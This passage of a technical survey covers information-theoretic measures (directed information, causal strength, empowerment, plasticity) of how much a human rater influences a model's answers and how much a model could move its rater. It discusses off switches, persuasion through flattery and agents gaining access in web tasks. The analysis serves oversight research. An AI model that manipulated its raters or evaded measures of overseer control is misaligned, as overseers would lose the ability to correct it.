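| 10% | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.919 |

Directed information falls as the copying improves because the model's past answers already predict what comes next, as in the earlier two-round exchange. With no errors, directed information is 0 and causal strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues concede that this limiting case is an unfair test of directed information, since no number of observations could distinguish an error-free exchange from two parties who never interact.

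Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, attribute the disagreement to a difference in what the measures capture, not to an error in either. In their account, directed information measures how much one sequence helps to predict another, while causal strength considers only the direct causes of the next value. They think the choice between them must depend on the problem. Directed information is suited to finding out whether a log of the rater's opinions would improve forecasts of the model's answers. Causal strength is the better guide to what would happen if the rater's opinions changed, because a low directed information value would be falsely reassuring there.

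They also argue that both measures hide rare events by averaging over them. At each point in a record, their alternative computes the relative entropy between two forecasts of the next item, one that uses the other sequence and one that doesn't. The average of these values is the directed information. For the earlier rater who answers 0 once in a hundred questions, and the model that copies her perfectly, the average is only 0.081 bits. Schamberg and Coleman's measure gives 6.64 bits when she answers 0 and 0.014 bits otherwise, so it picks out the cases where she made a difference. It still measures prediction, and an interventional version would need the same causal assumptions as the other measures.

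### Influence as a reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used similar calculations to train agents, usually to encourage influence. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives agents a bonus for changing what other agents do. After each action, the influencer computes the probabilities of the other agent's next move for each alternative action it could have taken in the same situation. It averages these to estimate how the other agent would behave if it did not know the influencer's action. The bonus is the relative entropy between the probabilities given the real action and this average.

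Suppose an influencer moves one time in ten, and another agent goes up with probability 0.9 if it sees the influencer move and 0.1 otherwise. The other agent then goes up 18% of the time. The influencer receives a reward of 1.79 bits when it moves and 0.04 bits when it stays still, for an average of 0.211 bits. Jaques and colleagues show that, in general, this average equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in the given situation.

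The bonus was tested in two games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In Cleanup, agents must clean a river for apples to grow, and in Harvest they share a limited supply of apples. Groups with the bonus eventually collected significantly more reward in both games than groups without it. In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from this movement that there was an apple it couldn't see.

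The bonus doesn't require the influence to be helpful, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others non-cooperatively. They argue that this problem disappears when the influence goes through messages, because a listener trained only on its own reward will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. This argument doesn't apply to human raters, who aren't trained this way and may keep believing persuasive but false messages.

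Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a robot arm can affect an object. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the arm's action and the object's next position in a given situation. They compute it as if the arm chose its actions uniformly at random, because if the arm always took the same action, the mutual information would be zero even while it held the object. A neural network predicts the object's next position for each of 64 random actions, and the measure is the average relative entropy between each prediction and the mixture of all 64.

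The measure depends on the situation, not on the action taken. An arm that is next to an object but moves away counts as having influence, since another action would have moved the object. For the cautious model, with the rater's opinion as the action, the measure is 0 bits when the truth is 0 and 1 bit when the truth is 1. A developer could use it to find the questions where the rater's opinion can affect the answer.

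On a simulated task where the arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, causal action influence ranked a situation with influence above one without it 97% of the time, compared with 79% for a physical contact signal. When causal action influence was added to the task reward as a bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it. With influence as its only reward, the arm learned to grasp, lift and hold the object after 2,000 episodes. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later combined the two lines of work by rewarding each agent for its causal influence on the other agents' next states.

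These calculations had unusual advantages. In their first experiments, Jaques and colleagues could feed any action into the other agent's network and observe its response. Seitzer and colleagues assumed that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which rules out a hidden common cause of the action and its effect. Someone with only a log of a rater's opinions and a model's answers has neither advantage.

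### What passive records must satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out three conditions under which passive records of human preferences have a causal meaning: consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity. They borrow from the analysis of medical trials, in which each patient has one potential outcome with the treatment and another without it, and only one of them occurs. In the rater example, the treatment is the opinion that the model sees, and the potential outcomes are the answers it would give to each opinion. If the conditions hold, the recorded answers to a given opinion show what the model would answer if an experimenter set that opinion. This also requires that cases do not affect one another and that the system stays the same while the records accumulate.

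Consistency means that the recorded answer is the model's response to the recorded opinion. Suppose the rater revises some of her opinions before the model answers, but the log keeps her first drafts, so that one logged opinion in ten is wrong. The deferential model will then seem to copy her only 90% of the time, and the analyst will find 0.531 bits of influence instead of the true 1 bit. Consistency also fails if the log merges different treatments. A model may follow "it is definitely 1" and ignore "maybe 1", so the effect of an opinion of 1 depends on wording that the log omits.

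Unconfoundedness is the assumption that no unmeasured variable drives both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. It fails for the truth-following model if the log omits the true answer. The opinion then seems to raise the chance of an answer of 1 from 10% to 90%, although its real effect is zero. If the log includes the true answer, an analyst can compare cases that share it and average the results:

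P(a|do(h)) = Σ P(c) P(a|h,c)

This correctly gives ½ after either opinion for the truth-following model, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the noisily deferential model. In real preference data, the hidden variable may be a trait of the user, such as expertise, that affects both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer.

Positivity requires every value of the supposed cause to occur with some probability in every relevant circumstance. A rater who is always right violates it, because she never says 0 when the truth is 1, or 1 when the truth is 0. The truth-following model and the deferential model then produce identical records, in which truth, opinion and answer always agree. Collecting more cases or recording the true answer would not distinguish them. The causal strength of H → A is 0 for the truth-following model and 1 bit for the deferential model, but computing it requires knowing what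 each would do if the opinion and the truth differed. Janzing and colleagues assume that these responses exist but say that they cannot be determined from observational data, even by someone who knows the whole causal graph.

A failure of positivity can hide how much influence there is, as well as whether there is any. An example from Ay and Polani can be read as a model with two advisers, a rater and a second agent, who are both always right. One version of the model copies the rater. Another follows the advisers when they agree and would toss a coin if they disagreed. Since the advisers always agree, both versions produce the same records, but the information flow from the rater to the model with the second agent's advice fixed is 1 bit for the first version and 0.31 bits for the second.

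Real prompts cannot satisfy positivity in this strict form, because almost every text is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax it by assuming that preferences depend on a limited number of underlying features, such as topic or length, and that every combination of those features can occur. This weaker condition still fails when features always occur together. If the rater is hesitant whenever she is wrong and confident whenever she is right, nobody can tell from the log whether a model rejected her wrong opinions because they were wrong or because she sounded hesitant.

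If cases interfere with one another, an analyst who compares each answer only with the opinion in the same case may miss the influence of those opinions. Suppose a model with a memory copies the rater's opinion on the previous question, and the questions are unrelated. Her opinions determine every answer after the first, but the answers match her current opinions half the time, and the mutual information within each case is 0.

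If a system changes while its records are being collected, the pooled records can give a causal strength that is wrong for every version of the system. Suppose a model is truth-following for the first half of the log and deferential for the second. The pooled records look like those of a model that tosses a coin whenever the truth and the opinion differ. An analyst would compute a causal strength of 0.39 bits from them, although the true values were 0 bits in the first half and 1 bit in the second. Janzing and colleagues state that, for a single time series, the rule that produces each value must stay constant. Training on a rater's verdicts is meant to change that rule, so an analyst who studies a model during training cannot simply pool its records.

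### What randomisation repairs

An experimenter can drop two of these assumptions by tossing a coin to choose the opinion that the model sees. The coin is independent of the true answer, so nothing confounds the displayed opinion and the model's answer. It also produces wrong opinions half the time, which restores positivity even if the real rater never errs. The mutual information between the displayed opinion and the model's answer is then 0 bits for the truth-following model, 1 bit for the deferential model and 0.531 bits for the noisily deferential one. The experimenter does not need to know the true answers to measure it. Researchers intervene in this way when they edit the opinion that a user states in a prompt.

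The experimenter should still record the true answers where possible, because randomising the opinion does not remove synergy. As with the two coins, a model that answers 1 exactly when the truth and the opinion differ would show 0 bits of mutual information with a random opinion. The cautious model would show 0.311 bits. Conditioning on the truth raises these figures to 1 bit and 0.5 bits. Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information equals causal strength when a cause is independent of the effect's other parents. That condition holds here because the coin makes the opinion independent of the truth.

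Sometimes an experimenter can choose what to assign but not what the model sees. Chaves, Luft and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities*, consider a drug trial in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. They prove that the causal strength of the treatment on the response is at least the mutual information between the assignment and the response, provided that the assignment is independent of all hidden factors and affects the response only through the treatment. If an interface reverses one assigned opinion in ten, this bound is 0.531 bits for the deferential model, whose true value is 1, and 0.320 bits for the noisily deferential model, whose true value is 0.531.

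The same bound applies when a developer assigns raters to questions at random and lets them give their own opinions. Suppose one rater answers 1 on 80% of questions and another does so on 20%. The deferential model's answers then carry 0.278 bits about which rater was assigned, so the causal strength of the opinions is at least 0.278 bits. The truth-following model's answers carry no information about the rater. If both raters answered 1 equally often, the bound would be 0 for both models and would not distinguish them. The bound could also mislead if the model recognised a rater by her writing style and responded to that instead of to her opinion.

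Randomising a single opinion isn't enough for a conversation in which the model also influences the rater. Tsur and colleagues show that the backward flow of information, from model to rater, exactly equals the average relative entropy between observing a whole sequence of inputs and setting it by intervention. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) concludes that records can replace an experiment when the backward flow is small. Both results assume that no outside variable drives both sequences, so they would not apply to a log that omits the true answers.

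If the experimenter randomises only the first opinion, the rater's later opinions still respond to the model. If a script supplies a random opinion in every round, the experiment shows how the model responds to opinions, but it removes the model's influence on the rater. Measuring that influence requires a separate experiment in which the experimenter randomises the answers the rater sees.

An intervention may also create a situation that the model would never meet in use. The real rater is right 90% of the time, while the coin is right only 50% of the time. A model that defers to people with a good track record might follow the rater in practice but ignore the random opinions, so the experiment would find little influence even though the rater normally has a great deal. Ay and Polani give a related warning about their own analogy of adding tracer to a river. A little tracer barely disturbs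 the water, but information flows are not additive, so injecting noise into a system may not reveal the flow that was there before. Randomising only a small share of cases would partly address the problem by keeping the rater's track record close to normal, but the experimenter would need many more questions to get a precise estimate.

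## Empowerment and plasticity as limits on possible influence

Mutual information, directed information and causal strength all depend on what the overseer did. If the rater answers 1 to every question, all three are 0 for the deferential model, even though the model would follow her if she ever answered 0. Channel capacity does not depend on the answers she actually gives, because it is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all ways of choosing the input.

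Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later observations. They wanted a measure of control that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. For an action A and a later observation S, it is:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

In *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) specify that the channel must be causal. Its probabilities are those of S after an intervention on A, so the analyst has to rule out any common cause of A and S and any influence of S on A.

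When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stay still. In open space, one step can leave it on any of five squares, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits. Two steps in open space allow 25 sequences of moves but only 13 final squares, which gives 3.70 bits. An action with no effect that the agent can observe does not increase its empowerment.

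### The rater's capacity over the answer

In the rater's case, the action is her opinion and the observation is the model's answer. She has the most influence over the deferential and the noisily deferential models when she gives each opinion half the time, so the capacity equals the mutual information under a randomised opinion. The truth-following model gives each answer half the time whatever she says, so her capacity over it is 0.

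| Model | I(A;H), rater right 90% of the time | I(A;H), rater always says 1 | Capacity from H to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-following | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Deferential | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisily deferential | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

An analyst who used the observed probabilities instead of the interventional ones would also get 0.531 bits for the truth-following model, because maximising over the input corrects for the rater's habits but not for confounding.

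An even split is not always best. The cautious model answers 1 only when the truth and the opinion are both 1, so an opinion of 0 always produces an answer of 0, while an opinion of 1 produces each answer half the time. For channels like this, analysts use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues set out. It starts with a guess at the input probabilities and gives each input h a score:

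d(h) = Σ P(a|do(h)) log₂ [ P(a|do(h)) / P(a) ]

The score d(h) is the relative entropy between the answers that follow h and the overall mixture of answers. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each input by 2^d(h), rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats. The average score is the current estimate of the capacity.

With an even split, the model answers 0 three times in four. An opinion of 0 scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. An opinion of 1 scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits. Since an opinion of 0 has the higher score, its probability rises.

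| Round | Share of opinions that are 1 | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit both opinions score the same, so using either more often gains nothing. The starting guess must give every input some probability, because the method updates probabilities by multiplication and multiplying zero always gives zero. An analyst who started from the habits of a rater who always says 1 would therefore get a capacity of 0 for every model.

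The figure of 0.322 bits applies when the truth is unknown. Salge and colleagues also define empowerment for each state of the world, which here means computing it separately for each true answer. For the cautious model, the average is then 0.5 bits, the same as the causal strength of H → A. Knowing more about the state can raise the average but never lower it. Maximising over the input doesn't remove the problem of synergy. If a model answers 1 exactly when the truth and the opinion differ, the capacity is still 0 unless the analyst takes the truth into account.

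### An off switch that nobody presses

Suppose a supervisor has an off switch that always stops an agent, but has never pressed it. The mutual information between the switch and the agent's behaviour is 0. If the supervisor pressed the switch on one occasion in a thousand, the mutual information would be 0.011 bits. The channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, and it describes the supervisor's control better than the mutual information does.

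However, the log of an unused switch is not enough to establish that capacity, because a disconnected switch, which has a capacity of 0, would leave the same log. Positivity fails here again, so someone has to press the switch to measure its capacity. If test presses stop the agent only half the time, the channel has the same probabilities as the cautious model's, and its capacity is 0.322 bits.

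Capacity also ignores the direction of an effect. A switch wired backwards, so that the agent runs only while someone holds it down, has a capacity of 1 bit. So does a model that always gives the opposite of the rater's opinion. Someone who knows about the reversal can fully control either one, but both are dangerous if the user is unaware of it.

### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

The original definition covers several steps by treating a whole sequence of actions as one large action, which the agent chooses beforehand. This is open-loop empowerment. In the closed-loop version, which Abel and colleagues adopt from Philippe Capdepuy, the agent can react to what it observes along the way, and directed information takes the place of mutual information:

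Closed-loop empowerment = max over agents of I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ)

Suppose a model asks for feedback as either a score or a comparison, with equal probability. If the rater uses the requested form, the model gives her opinion as its answer. Otherwise, it chooses its answer by tossing a coin. A rater who reads the request before replying can determine the answer every time, so her closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. If she has to choose the form in advance, it matches the request half the time, and her open-loop empowerment is 0.5 bits.

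The value of 0.5 bits counts the model's request among her observations. Klyubin and colleagues' measure, as Abel and colleagues write it, uses only the last observation, which here is the final answer. That answer matches her opinion three times in four, so this measure gives 0.189 bits. Abel and colleagues state that their general definition reduces to this measure for open-loop agents, but their proof ends with a formula that includes all the observations, and the example shows that the two formulas can give different values.

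Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would change little in most scenarios and make the computation much harder. It is less safe to assume that feedback matters little in conversations, where people usually reply to what they have just read.

### Plasticity

Plasticity is the corresponding limit on how much an agent's observations could influence what it does. Abel and colleagues wanted to measure this over any stretch of an agent's life, such as the effect of early feedback on later answers. Ordinary directed information requires two sequences of the same length that start together, so they generalised it. For observations from step a to step b and actions from step c to step d, the generalised directed information is:

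I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]) = Σᵢ I(O[a:min(b,i)] ; Aᵢ | O[1:a−1], A[1:i−1])

The sum runs from the later of a and c up to d. Each term measures how much information the observations in the chosen window give about one action, beyond what earlier observations and the agent's past actions give. Plasticity is the largest value of this sum over a set of environments.

If a model receives a random opinion in round 1, gives fixed answers in rounds 1 and 2, and repeats the opinion in rounds 3, 4 and 5, its plasticity from the first opinion to the last three answers is 1 bit. All of it comes from round 3, because that answer determines the next two.

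Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity in a given environment is positive exactly when, at some step, the observations in the window reduce uncertainty about the next action. This follows because plasticity is a sum of conditional mutual information terms, none of which can be negative, so the total is positive only if at least one term is. An agent that always gives the same answer therefore has zero plasticity, as does one whose actions depend only on its past actions or on how much time has passed.

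Plasticity is also zero in any deterministic environment, since the agent's past actions determine what it will observe. Suppose the set of environments contains one rater who always says 0 and another who always says 1. The deferential model changes every answer when one rater replaces the other, but its plasticity is 0 with each of them, so the maximum over the set is also 0. The maximum can reflect this dependence only if the set includes a rater whose opinions vary unpredictably.

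### The mirror and the trade-off

An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove this by noting that agents and environments are the same kind of object. Each takes the history so far and produces the next symbol, possibly at random. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns an agent into an environment and the formula for plasticity into the formula for empowerment. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Similarly, a rater's potential influence on a model equals the model's potential responsiveness to the rater. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it lets a developer test a claim about either quantity by measuring the other.

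Their second theorem limits the sum of the two quantities for one agent in one environment. If the chosen windows contain k observations and l actions, then:

Empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(k log₂|O|, l log₂|A|)

Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. The key step is the conservation law for directed information, which Abel and colleagues extend to arbitrary windows. It makes the two directions add up to a single conditional mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. The entropy in turn cannot exceed the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of options. (The printed theorem counts one step too few in each window. For a single round it would give a limit of 0, although a model that copies a random opinion has a plasticity of 1 bit.)

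If a model perfectly copies a rater's two random yes-or-no opinions, its plasticity is 2 bits. That is the limit for both directions combined, so no information can flow from the model to the rater over those two rounds. When the model copies less exactly, the total stays below the limit. In the earlier two-round exchanges, where the model copied the rater nine times in ten, the two directions added up to 1.062 and 1.000 bits, so either could have been larger without reducing the other.

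The theorem applies to one agent and one environment, so it does not show that a system that is easy to steer must be bad at steering others. A system could have maximal plasticity with a rater who tosses coins, as the deferential model does, and nearly maximal empowerment over another rater who adopts whatever it says. Abel and colleagues add that the tension may ease when the two capacities concern different periods, so an agent might alternate between absorbing information and exerting control. A developer should therefore not take a model's responsiveness to feedback as evidence that it cannot manipulate the people who give it.

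### Isolating the overseer

In this framework the environment is everything outside the agent, which in the rater example includes the question, the evidence about its answer, and the rater. The truth-following model has a plasticity of 1 bit because its answer changes whenever the truth does. The deferential model also has a plasticity of 1 bit, so plasticity does not distinguish responsiveness to facts from responsiveness to a person.

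Counting only the rater's opinions as observations does not solve the problem. Plasticity is a maximum over environments, and one of these may contain a rater who is always right. Her opinions then predict every answer of the truth-following model, so its plasticity is again 1 bit. When there are just two parties, the agent's actions depend only on its own randomness and the history it shares with its environment. Once the analyst splits the environment into an overseer and everything else, the rest can be a common cause of the overseer's behavior and the agent's.

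To isolate the overseer's influence, the analyst needs to condition on all other observations that affect the answer. The environments should differ only in how the overseer forms her opinions, with the same distribution of questions and evidence. They must also include overseers who are sometimes wrong, or the overseers' opinions will not vary after conditioning.

| Model | All observations | Opinions only | Opinions, given the truth |
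|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-following | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deferential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisily deferential | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the last column measures the rater's own influence. The analyst must also hold the model fixed, including its weights and instructions. Otherwise the analyst could mistake a change in the model between tests for an effect of the overseer.

### How far a system could move its rater

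The same calculation in reverse gives the capacity of the channel from a system's messages to a rater's later verdicts. The original one-round example has no such channel, so suppose instead that the rater sees the answer and then gives a second opinion. If the answer differs from her first opinion, she switches to it half the time.

If we ignore the rater's first opinion, her second opinion matches the model's answer three times in four, which gives a capacity of 0.189 bits. If the model knows her first opinion, the capacity rises to 0.322 bits, because the model can choose its answer based on whether it needs to change her mind. Being able to predict what a rater thinks therefore increases a model's potential influence over her.

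The capacity from a system's answers to a rater's verdicts should be high when the rater is accurate. If she approves every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, her verdicts depend entirely on the system's output, and the capacity is 1 bit. To measure whether the system can persuade her to change her verdict, an experimenter would keep the answer the same and vary only the accompanying message. If her verdict never changes, the capacity from message to verdict is 0. If it does change, the cause may be flattery or a good argument, and capacity doesn't distinguish them because the measure doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

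Such an experiment can only provide a lower bound on the capacity. Nobody can try every message on a human rater, and a rater who resists a hundred prepared arguments might still be persuaded by another. Adding a message to the set can raise the capacity but not reduce it.

### Choosing a policy for its plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, developed a method for finding policies with high plasticity. They work with Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their equation defines the value of having been in state s and taken action a:

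V(s,a) = max over π of the average of log₂ [ π(a′|s,a,s′) / q(a′|s,a) ] + γV(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the new state, a′ is the agent's next action and π is the policy that chooses it. The term q is the probability of a′ averaged over the possible new states, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The logarithm measures how much the new state changes the agent's choice of action, so its average is the information that the state provides about that action.

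Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution. When they compare two candidate value functions under the same policy, the logarithms cancel, so each step multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. They also prove that deterministic policies are sufficient, since randomizing the action would only make it depend less on the state.

In a test with two states and two actions, the method reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In another test, the agent chose a room where every action had a random result over a room where it could move freely. The random room always gave it something new to react to. By the same logic, an agent that maximised plasticity would prefer an erratic rater to a consistent one. High plasticity alone is therefore a poor target for a system meant to accept correction.

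The equation uses only the previous state and action, whereas directed information uses the whole past. Lucas and Precup acknowledge this difference and found that policies with equal value in their equation could differ in total plasticity. They also fix the environment and search over policies, while the definition of plasticity fixes the agent and searches over environments. Their method could therefore identify the policy that a given rater would influence most, but it could not measure how much a different rater could influence an existing model.

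### Estimating empowerment from text

These calculations need a list of possible states, which is hard to obtain when an agent reads and writes text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed an estimator for such agents called EELMA. It estimates what they call effective empowerment, the average mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state. They randomly choose how many steps ahead the later state is, with nearer steps more likely.

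Unlike channel capacity, this quantity depends on the actions the agent actually tends to take. It measures realised influence, despite its name.

EELMA converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar lists. It then trains two scoring functions to distinguish the true later observation from observations in other runs. One function uses only the current observation, and the other also uses the action. The average difference between their scores is the estimate.

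Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid with movable boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. Both are simple enough to compute effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values, where 1 means that both put all cases in the same order. When another model reworded the observations, direct counting had typical errors of 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 bits for EELMA. Removing the instructions to reason step by step before acting lowered agents' empowerment scores from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

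They then applied EELMA to four models in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. In three of the four domains, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward, and reward was higher for tasks completed in fewer steps. The shopping domain showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39. This was higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited, but with so few points, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

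Agents sometimes had high estimated empowerment without succeeding at their tasks. On the Reddit tasks, about 40% of one model's runs left the test site for external websites, which raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help it complete the tasks. Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of one model on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the airline domain, larger models had both higher empowerment and higher reward. In the retail domain, where all three models nearly always failed, the smaller ones had higher empowerment because they made varied invalid requests and received varied error messages.

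In another experiment, researchers looked for moments when an agent gains access to more resources. Agents had to find a password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel, which one model managed in 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when they typed invalid ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative figure reflects error in the estimator. Still, the difference suggests that the estimator could help monitors find important actions.

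Song and colleagues state that their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. The measure correlates with task performance, meaning that agents that can steer web pages and puzzles towards different states often earn more reward. An agent could have this ability without being persuasive, or the reverse.

The measure can also miss persuasion that happens every time. Suppose a model sends the same argument whenever a rater objects, and she always gives in. The state fully determines the model's action, so the model's effective empowerment is 0. It would be positive if the model sometimes stayed silent and the rater then maintained her objection.

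A positive score can also occur without influence, because the estimator does not account for the agent's goal, which can affect both its current action and its later ones. If agents with one goal always begin with a harmless greeting and agents with another do not, the greeting will predict their later states without causing them. To measure a model's influence over a rater, an experimenter could use the rater's next verdict as the later state and choose the model's messages at random from a fixed set, so that the model's goal and habits do not affect which message the rater sees.

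## Whether the influence people keep serves their goals

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about and tell apart, whether or not she wants any of them. Some researchers see this as a strength, because an assistant can increase a user's empowerment without knowing what she wants.

### Empowerment as an assistant's objective

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) propose that an assistant should maximise the influence of a person's actions, rather than follow the usual approach of inferring her goal from her behaviour and helping her reach it. They point out that people may act against their own goals, not know them or change them, and that an assistant can do harm by optimising a wrong guess. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues had already tried maximising influence in *AvE* (2020), with a simulated assistant that moved blocks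 out of a simulated person's way. They approximated her empowerment by how widely her final positions varied when she moved at random.

Myers and colleagues' objective is effective empowerment, the quantity that EELMA estimates, summed over time. They also relate it to reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward. The result requires that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. It depends heavily on the last assumption, which makes the person equally likely to want any state, so no influence is useless.

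In the block-moving task with two blocks, the new method eventually matched AvE. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, the new method scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 39.2 for one that inferred the person's reward. A program trained to imitate human play took the person's role, and Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

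They also criticize their own objective. Having a child leaves a family with fewer holiday destinations to choose from, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children.

### Attainment and revelation

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from what a person could achieve. For each goal g on a list, her capability C(g) is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines these capabilities:

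Individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable goals over uncertain ones. Someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she instead has two goals, each achieved half the time whatever she does, she has log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit with ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows:

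Revelation = I(G;ξ|s)

G is her goal, which is equally likely to be any of N goals; ξ is the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps; and s is the starting state. Revelation measures how much an observer would learn about her goal by watching the sequence of states. It cannot exceed log₂ N, and it is 0 if she acts the same way whatever her goal.

### The chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these quantities come in a fixed order. With A for the person's actions and B for a floor calculated from her individual power:

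B ≤ I(G;ξ|s) ≤ I(A → ξ|s) ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, the maximum directed information over all the ways she might act. Her actual behaviour is one of those ways, so the directed information it produces cannot exceed her empowerment.

The middle inequality holds because her goal affects the world only through her actions:

I(A → ξ|s) = I(G;ξ|s) + I(A → ξ|G,s)

The last term is the influence that her goal does not explain, such as the effect of trying things at random. It cannot be negative, and it is 0 if her goal and the states so far determine each action.

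For the first inequality, suppose that no sequence of states satisfies two goals. An observer can then guess that her goal was whichever one came about, and this guess is right at least as often as she attains her goal. Fano's inequality turns the observer's error rate into a limit on the uncertainty that remains. If the guess is wrong with probability ε, at most h(ε) bits remain about whether it was right, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. When it is wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) further bits remain about which other goal she had. The floor is therefore:

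B = log₂ N − h(ε) − ε log₂(N − 1), where ε = 1 − 2^(individual power)/N

If this ε is higher than the error rate of random guessing, B is 0. For two goals that are each attainable 90% of the time, with ζ = 1, ε is 0.1 and B is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The chain starts with B rather than individual power because individual power can exceed empowerment.

### Nine bits of useless influence

The inequalities do not work in reverse, so high empowerment does not guarantee that anyone can attain a goal. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person in a hub with four rooms around it has three steps and wants to enter one of the rooms. There is also a board of seven toggle switches that nobody cares about. One assistant makes the switches work but keeps the doors shut, while another opens the doors and disables the switches.

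With the switches working, she can flip one of seven or do nothing at each of three steps, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the doors open, she can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay in the hub, so there are 13 possible sequences and her empowerment is 3.70 bits.

| Assistant | Empowerment | Revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|
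| Switches work, doors shut | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Doors open, switches disabled | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

An observer can tell exactly which room she wants from the room she enters when the doors are open, but learns nothing about her goal when they are shut, because heading for any room has the same result. The other 1.70 bits of empowerment come from being able to wait or stay out, which she doesn't need. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches, and more switches or more steps would widen the gap without limit. An overseer who can change the length, tone and format of a system's reports, but not what the system does, is in much the same position.

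Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this objection to all work on empowerment-based assistance, but it is weaker against effective empowerment. If a person keeps trying the shut doors, her actions share no mutual information with later states, so an assistant maximising that quantity would open the doors, and it would go wrong only if she started playing with the switches.

### An interface that swaps two goals

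The second counterexample affects both kinds of empowerment. An interface offers two goals and delivers the one the person is pursuing in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns her goal completely in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, so revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor is only 0.531 bits because Fano's inequality does not take into account that failures are recognisable.

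Suppose someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other one 90% of the time. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer what she wanted. If each goal has its own button, empowerment also stays the same, as it did when the off switch was wired backwards. Attainment falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls to 0 with it.

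### Fifty thousand random situations

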